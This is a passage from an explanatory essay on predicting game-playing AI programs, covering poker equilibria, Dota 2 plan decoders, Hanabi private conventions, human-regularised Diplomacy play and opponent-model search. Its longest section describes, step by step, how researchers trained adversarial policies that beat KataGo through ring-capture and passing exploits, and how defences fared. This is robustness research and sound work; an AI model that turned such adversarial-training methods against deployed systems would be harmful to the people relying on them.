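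Chess becomes a game of this kind under Fog of War rules, which show players only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this variant. It has to reason about what its opponent knows and how to gather information, as well as calculate moves. Even a complete table of results for ordinary chess wouldn't provide the frequencies such a program needs to randomise its moves.

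### Why even the frequencies can be uncertain

A game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose that in the poker example A may be dealt either of two worthless hands, a seven-high or a six-high, each with probability 1/4. One bet in three still has to be a bluff, but it doesn't matter which worthless hands A bluffs with. A could always bluff with the seven-high and never with the six-high, do the reverse, or bluff half the time with each.

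B sees A bet 75% of the time under all three strategies, but they differ for a predictor who can see A's cards. Under the first two, the hand determines whether A bets, so the only randomness comes from the deal, and a predictor who knows the strategy is always right. Under the third, the match rate can't exceed 75%. A predictor who expects the first strategy when A uses the second is wrong about every worthless hand and has a match rate of only 50%.

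In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same average result. Two training runs can therefore produce strategies that choose moves with different frequencies but are equally strong. With three or more players, this guarantee disappears, because strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. Brown and Sandholm judged Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, by whether it beat strong human players, since there is no theoretical guarantee that an equilibrium strategy does well in that game.

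Recomputing the strategy during play adds more uncertainty. Suppose Ataraxos is choosing between two moves that have the same probability under both π₀ and ρ. In the new policy, the ratio of their probabilities is

e^((difference in value) / (α + β))

If α + β is 0.1 and the sampled positions put the first move ahead by 0.02, it gets a probability of 55%. Another sample might put it behind by 0.02, giving it 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second copy of the program can produce different probabilities as well as a different move. Someone with a copy could average over many runs, but would also need to know the program's hidden pieces. An opponent doesn't know them and has to average over every arrangement that fits the program's play so far.

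### Plans in real-time games

In real-time strategy games, players act continuously and usually see only part of the map. A program makes thousands of small decisions in a game, so predicting each one would be of little use to an opponent, who would rather know where the next attack will come.

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, beat the world champions, a team called OG, in April 2019. It has five networks, each controlling one character, and none of them chooses from a list of plans. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the networks' memory. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict from the memory when a character would destroy a tower, reach a place on the map, or die. The correct answer at time *t* was

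y(t) = max(γ · y(t + 1), x(t))

where x(t) is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The answer is therefore close to 1 just before the event and lower the further away it is. With steps of about 0.13 seconds, it is about 0.6 a minute ahead.

In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. By then the decoders also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds later. In the second game, they correctly predicted that the team would go to a tower at the top of the map, and then also predicted that it would go to a tower on the left of the enemy base. The second prediction disappeared when an enemy character arrived to defend. In another example, the decoders predicted that a character would die, but it narrowly escaped.

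From these examples and from 1,000 self-play games, Raiman and colleagues conclude that the program plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. There is good evidence that the program's memory helps to predict attacks, and the predictions reached further ahead as training went on. But the time figures come from the earliest correct predictions, so they don't show how often predictions made a minute ahead are correct. Raiman and colleagues also didn't compare the decoders with a network that sees only the map. Characters walking toward a tower already suggest an attack, so some of these attacks may have been predictable from the map alone.

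People could spot some of OpenAI Five's habits by watching it play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the program used up resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people do, since people tend to save them for a better opportunity. Its results were even more predictable. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those its opponents abandoned.

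DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019. During training, DeepMind often had it follow opening plans sampled from people's games, which kept it from settling on a single opening. So someone who had studied one of its games could not assume that the next would begin the same way.

The winner is less certain when a program plays the best humans. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest human players of this simpler strategy game 189–67 and 32–18. Always predicting a win for the program would have been right in 74% and 64% of those games.

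### Private codes in Hanabi

Partners need to predict each other, so unpredictable play lowers their score. The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a limited hint about the colours or ranks in a partner's hand.

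A good hint conveys more than its literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. Self-play encourages such codes because all the players are copies of one program. If a "blue" hint happens to precede a successful play of the leftmost card a few times, training strengthens both the hint and the response until the code is reliable. Another training run may attach a different meaning to the same hint.

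Programs trained together can become extremely good this way. Sokota and colleagues built a version of Ataraxos for Hanabi that averages 24.86 points with three players and gets a perfect score in 90% of games. In these tests, copies of the program filled every seat.

To find out whether programs can also play with strangers, researchers use cross-play, which combines programs from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses this measure and proposes a way to improve the score. During training, it renames the colours at random for one partner but not the other. Training then maximises

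average over renamings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the team's score, π the program's policy and φ(π) the same policy with the colours renamed.

Suppose a player has to tell a partner which of two cards to play and can only say "red" or "blue". "Red" can mean the left card and "blue" the right, or the reverse. Partners trained together succeed every time with either code. Partners trained separately use the same code half the time and otherwise always play the wrong card, so they succeed 50% of the time on average. With Other-Play, every colour code also averages 50% in training, so if some other signal works 90% of the time whatever the colours are called, the program will learn that signal instead.

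Ranks aren't interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2, so Other-Play still allows codes based on rank. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes an Other-Play program that almost always hints at the rank of a playable card. If the red 1 and red 2 have been played and the partner draws the red 3, the program hints "3", and the partner assumes the card is red and plays it.

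*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* also shows how to find such codes by observing play. It records 1,000 games and counts how often each action by one player follows each action by the other. If playing the leftmost card nearly always follows "blue", the pattern appears in the counts. So a private code can be quite predictable to someone who has watched enough games, but a new partner has to play without having seen any.

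### Removing the codes

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further than renaming colours. At its first level, a program learns to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint then conveys only its literal content, so the partners can't develop a code. At each later level, the program interprets earlier moves as if a player from the level below had made them. The later levels bring back some conventions, but these should appear in the same order in every training run.

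The paper gives these average scores for three-player Hanabi. Clone Bot is a program trained to imitate people's games.

| Method | Trained together | Trained apart | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Without codes, partners trained together score about 3.5 points lower, while partners trained apart score about 3 points higher. The gain with Clone Bot is under one point, and its size is uncertain given the margins of error. Both methods score poorly with Clone Bot, perhaps partly because Clone Bot is itself a weak player. Still, the result suggests that programs can learn to interpret one another's moves much better than they interpret people's.

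*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* also builds up conventions in a fixed order, by training a series of programs that each learn to play with the one before. It tests them with separately trained partners, Clone Bot, the Other-Play program that hints at ranks, and another trained program that favours colour hints.

Cross-play scores may be too optimistic, because the separate runs usually differ only in their random numbers, while partners built by different teams would also differ in network design and training settings. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore combines Other-Play programs that differ in such details, in another cooperative card game, Yokai. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* had already found that more complicated networks could develop more varied strategies, which lowered their cross-play scores.

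Language models may have an advantage with unfamiliar partners because they have all learned from people's writing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one copy of Grok 3 Mini on Hanabi teams with copies of o4-mini. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini average 14.9 points and teams made up only of o4-mini average 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, whereas programs trained through self-play usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Both models also play far below the level of the specialised programs, so they may simply use fewer subtle codes that a partner could misunderstand.

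In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents write programs to play Hanabi and Yokai. The instructions say that each program will play with independently written partners, and warn against private conventions that work only when both sides use the same policy. The agents can test their programs only against themselves, so they have to judge which strategy an unfamiliar partner is most likely to understand.

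### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. On each turn, they write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army can support another player's attack only if its order names the attack that player actually ordered. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so each player has to guess what a potential ally will do and be predictable enough for the ally to guess correctly too.

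A program trained only through self-play may learn to cooperate in ways that people don't recognise. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, avoided this by penalising departures from a policy trained to imitate people. The same principle improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go. In its basic form, it gives each action a probability proportional to

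τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action *a*, u(a) is its expected score, and λ sets how closely the program follows people. Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second is worth 0.1 more.

| λ | Probability of the order people rarely choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |

A model of human play predicts the program well when λ is large, but when λ is small the predictor mainly needs to know the values. Bakhtin and colleagues use a range for λ instead of a single number and apply it to every player during self-play, so training produces both a model of human play and a program that responds well to it.

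Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo. So a program can stay fairly close to human play and still be strong in a game that depends on cooperation. But the tournament didn't measure how often the other players correctly predicted Diplodocus's orders.

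### A strong chess program with a weak partner

Chess normally has no partners, but *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) studies versions in which a strong program shares a side with a much weaker player. In one, a coin toss before each turn decides which of them moves. In the other, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. In both versions, the strong program has to leave positions that its partner can handle, because the partner may make or help choose the next move.

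Suppose the weak partner will make the side's next move. A sharp sacrifice has an expected score of 0.9 if the partner finds the right continuation and 0.3 otherwise. If the partner finds it 30% of the time, the sacrifice has an overall expected score of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. A quiet move with an expected score of 0.65 whatever the partner does is better, but an ordinary search would choose the sacrifice. To make this calculation, the strong program needs to predict its partner's moves, and it can use a model of human chess to do so.

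Hamade and colleagues found that programs designed to suit their partners beat a strong AlphaZero-style program in these versions of the game, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess. In the coin-toss version, the partner only needs to find a reasonable move in whatever position its teammate leaves, so it doesn't necessarily have to predict the teammate's moves.

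## Predicting a program well enough to beat it

A player who can leave a weak partner in manageable positions can also leave an opponent in positions that the opponent handles badly. *Nosce Hostem* (Donkers, 2003) illustrates this with a small game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can force a win by taking one match. But if the first player never takes three at once, and the second player knows this, the second player can also take one match, which leaves three. The first player won't take all three, so the second player takes whatever is left and wins.

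The second player can't predict whether the first will take one or two of those three matches, but wins either way. To beat an opponent, it is enough to know one move the opponent won't make in one position, and to be able to reach that position.

### Searching with a model of the opponent

Ordinary minimax assumes that the opponent will find the best reply according to the player's own evaluation. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as assuming that the opponent uses the same knowledge as the player. In 1993 David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch in Haifa and Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues in Maastricht independently developed an alternative, opponent-model search. On the player's own turns, it still chooses the move with the highest value. On the opponent's turns, it inserts the reply that a model of the opponent predicts:

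V(s) = V(s after r*), where r* is the reply with the lowest V_opp

Here V is the player's estimate of a position and V_opp is the opponent's. Both measure how good the position is for the player, so the opponent prefers low values. If the two estimates are always the same, the method reduces to minimax.

In an example from Donkers, the player chooses between two moves. The first is worth 7 under both methods. After the second, the opponent has two replies:

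| Reply to the second move | Player's estimate | Opponent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Reply 2 | 6 | 7 |

Minimax assumes that the opponent will choose reply 2, so it values the second move at 6 and plays the first. Opponent-model search predicts reply 1, because the opponent rates it lower, so it values the second move at 8 and plays that. Compared with playing the first move, the player gains 1 if this prediction is right and loses 1 if the opponent chooses reply 2.

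The gamble pays on average if the prediction is right with a probability above

risk / (risk + gain)

which is 50% here. If the wrong reply cost 5 instead of 1, the prediction would have to be right more than 83% of the time.

A predictor's overall match rate doesn't show whether it meets this standard, because the search favors positions where the predictor expects a mistake. Suppose a program makes an exploitable mistake in 2% of positions, and a predictor identifies all of these but also wrongly predicts a mistake in 5% of the others. In 95% of positions, it correctly predicts whether the program will make a mistake. But only 29% of the mistakes it predicts are real, so a player who relied on them would usually find no mistake to exploit.

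Even a correct prediction can lead the player into a worse position. The opponent in the example chooses reply 1 because it rates the resulting position at 6. If that estimate is right and the player's 8 is wrong, the player has given up a position worth 7 for one worth 6. Minimax partly protects against such errors because it assumes the opponent will avoid any position the player overrates.

These problems limited the method in practice. Donkers describes experiments in the board game Othello in which the program searched deeper than its opponent and knew exactly how that opponent evaluated positions. Modelling the opponent improved the program's results by at most 4% over minimax. In checkers, a wrong model could make play worse. According to a summary in ERCIM News, the method could succeed in several games, including chess, but only "under severe prerequisites".

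### Anti-computer play in chess

Chess programmers have used simpler ways of preparing for an opponent. Donkers reports that before a tournament game they often choose openings that have given the opponent trouble, make the program's evaluation more aggressive or defensive, or change its contempt factor. The contempt factor determines how good a position must be for the program to refuse a draw. Against a weak opponent, a program may play on from a slightly worse position because the opponent might make a mistake.

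Human players also learned to exploit programs' habits. The best-known method was to block the position with interlocked pawns. Captures then become rare, and progress may depend on regrouping several pieces before a single pawn advance. Such a plan can take 15 moves by each side, or 30 plies, far deeper than older programs normally searched. In 2003 Kasparov beat the program X3D Fritz in a blocked position where it moved its pieces back and forth without a useful plan. He needed to know only that it was unlikely to stop his own slow plan, not which piece it would move next.

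Hikaru Nakamura exploited a more specific weakness in a fast game against Rybka in 2008. He blocked the position and gave up material, so Rybka evaluated its own side as better. As a draw under the fifty-move rule approached, Rybka advanced a pawn to avoid it. This opened the position, and Nakamura won after more than 250 moves.

Playing this way still required great skill, and a wrong model could lose the game. If Kasparov did expect Deep Blue to decline the knight sacrifice in their last game, he relied on a predicted reply, as opponent-model search does, and the prediction was wrong. Deeper search and better evaluations have since made wins by this method very rare. Stockfish can still overrate extra pieces that it cannot use, but a person who knows this will draw against it more often than win.

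### Training an attacker against KataGo

A best response is the strategy that scores the most against one known, fixed opponent. The opponent's exploitability is the best response's score minus the score that perfect play guarantees. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, but any successful attacker gives a lower bound. If an attacker plays Black and White equally often, perfect play guarantees an average of 0.5 points per game. An attacker that wins 97% of its games averages 0.97 points, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

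In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use the network's parameters. KataGo stayed fixed, so it couldn't learn from its losses.

The attacker was a much smaller network of the same general design and started out random. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. At first it faced early, weak versions of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they gave the strongest version more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

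The attacker's search was a form of opponent-model search. On its own turns, it used the usual Monte Carlo tree search rule. On KataGo's turns, there were two ways to supply the reply:

- The cheap way drew a move at random from the probabilities in KataGo's policy. This is an accurate model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search.
- The expensive way ran a simulated KataGo search every time the attacker's own search reached one of KataGo's turns. With the right settings, this reproduces KataGo's play apart from its randomness. But if KataGo uses 4,096 visits per move, it makes the attacker's search thousands of times more expensive.

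Wang and colleagues trained their attackers with the method that takes less computing. Their first attacker exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in areas that KataGo's network counted as KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and under the computer rules in use KataGo got no points for those areas. This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. But it failed when KataGo searched with as few as 32 visits per move, and a rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

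The researchers then trained a second attacker against a version of KataGo with that rule. Training used about 2,200 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows this attacker's win rates against ordinary KataGo when it uses 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
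| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server, its rank was also about that of a novice. Its strength against KataGo came entirely from training against KataGo.

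### The group that looks safe

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first makes a small group that seems doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost, and it loses the game as a result.

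In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group on move 20 and started to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the researchers judge that even someone with a few months' experience might have found the right move. In games like this, KataGo typically rates its chances above 99% until shortly before the capture.

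The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position, which broke the ring without changing the best move or which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network counts the same empty points several times as information passes around the ring inside it, and so overestimates the group's safety. The researchers found a few channels in layer 26 that activated strongly on rings, but they didn't test whether changing those channels would remove the error.

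More search helps KataGo when the search looks far enough ahead to see the capture. In a test of ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits. But the attacker learned to set deeper traps for versions that searched more. In the attacker's wins, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before it at 10 million. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching with a billion visits.

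### How good the predictions had to be

The attacker won most of its games with a rather poor model of KataGo's replies. In Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's test, the policy's first choice matched the move chosen by a long search only about 60% of the time, and drawing moves at random from the policy would match less often. The rate may differ in the attacker's strange positions. But the attacker could guess wrong often and still win as long as KataGo kept leaving the ring undefended.

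Better predictions mattered when the timing was critical. The attacker lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The researchers reran the attacker's decision in each of these five positions, using simulated KataGo searches of different lengths to supply the replies.

| Visits in the simulated KataGo search | Winning positions kept, out of 5 |
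|---|---|
| 1 (policy only) | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

A simulation with 100 visits was enough in three of the five positions, though it is far weaker than the real opponent, which had a million visits.

The attack also worked, though much less often, when the attacker had a model of the wrong program. Against Leela Zero and another strong program, ELF OpenGo, it still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often met moves it hadn't allowed for. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, while a novice-level player would normally win none.

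### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

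Pelrine could predict that KataGo would surround the inner group and then fail to rescue the ring in time. He had no network to predict its next move, but he could adjust to whatever it played in between. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which concerns predicting every move. A much weaker player can predict a program's systematic error even though most of its ordinary moves remain hard to guess.

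Finding the error was much harder than using it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo for about three years without exploiting this weakness. Rings are rare in normal play, so people had little chance to notice it. The researchers also tried simple scripted attackers, such as one that mirrors the opponent's moves and one that plays at random near the edge. None worked well once KataGo used at least 4 visits per move.

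The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from such defeats that the programs shouldn't be called "superhuman". If the word means that no person can beat a program by any method, these versions of KataGo aren't superhuman. But they are still far stronger than any person in ordinary play, which is the sense that matters for predicting most of their moves.

### What happened to the defences

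From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days against the new versions. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so part of what it had learned was specific to one version.

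*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was Wu's training, which by then included more kinds of rings. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, which fits Wu's explanation of the error, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly.

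| Target program | Attacker's win rate | Target's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer program | 78% | 65,536 |

All four attackers won by capturing rings, but the rings differed in shape. The attacker of the May 2024 network made larger, longer rings, while the one that beat the nine-round defence preferred rings with a very small group inside. People see little difference between these shapes and can defend against all of them in the same way. The defended networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

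The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series at high search levels. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The transformer is weaker than KataGo and plays at about the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits, so its losses are weaker evidence about superhuman play. They still suggest that the convolutional network wasn't the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program trained that way only plays opponents with the same blind spot.

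The researchers also found an attack that didn't involve rings of stones. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then prevented it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more. So a program can still have other predictable errors after one is removed.

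Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is the computing required, because finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Another option is a program that keeps learning while people try to exploit it, so that an attacker would be training against an out-of-date copy.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether the versions in use in 2026 have the same weakness. KataGo's strength in normal games doesn't settle this, since the 2022 version had the weakness and was also far stronger than any professional. Finding out would require training a new attacker against a fixed copy of a current network, which could take a lot of computation. From the trend in their results, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that reaching a 90%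 win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 processor-days, more than four times what the original attack used.
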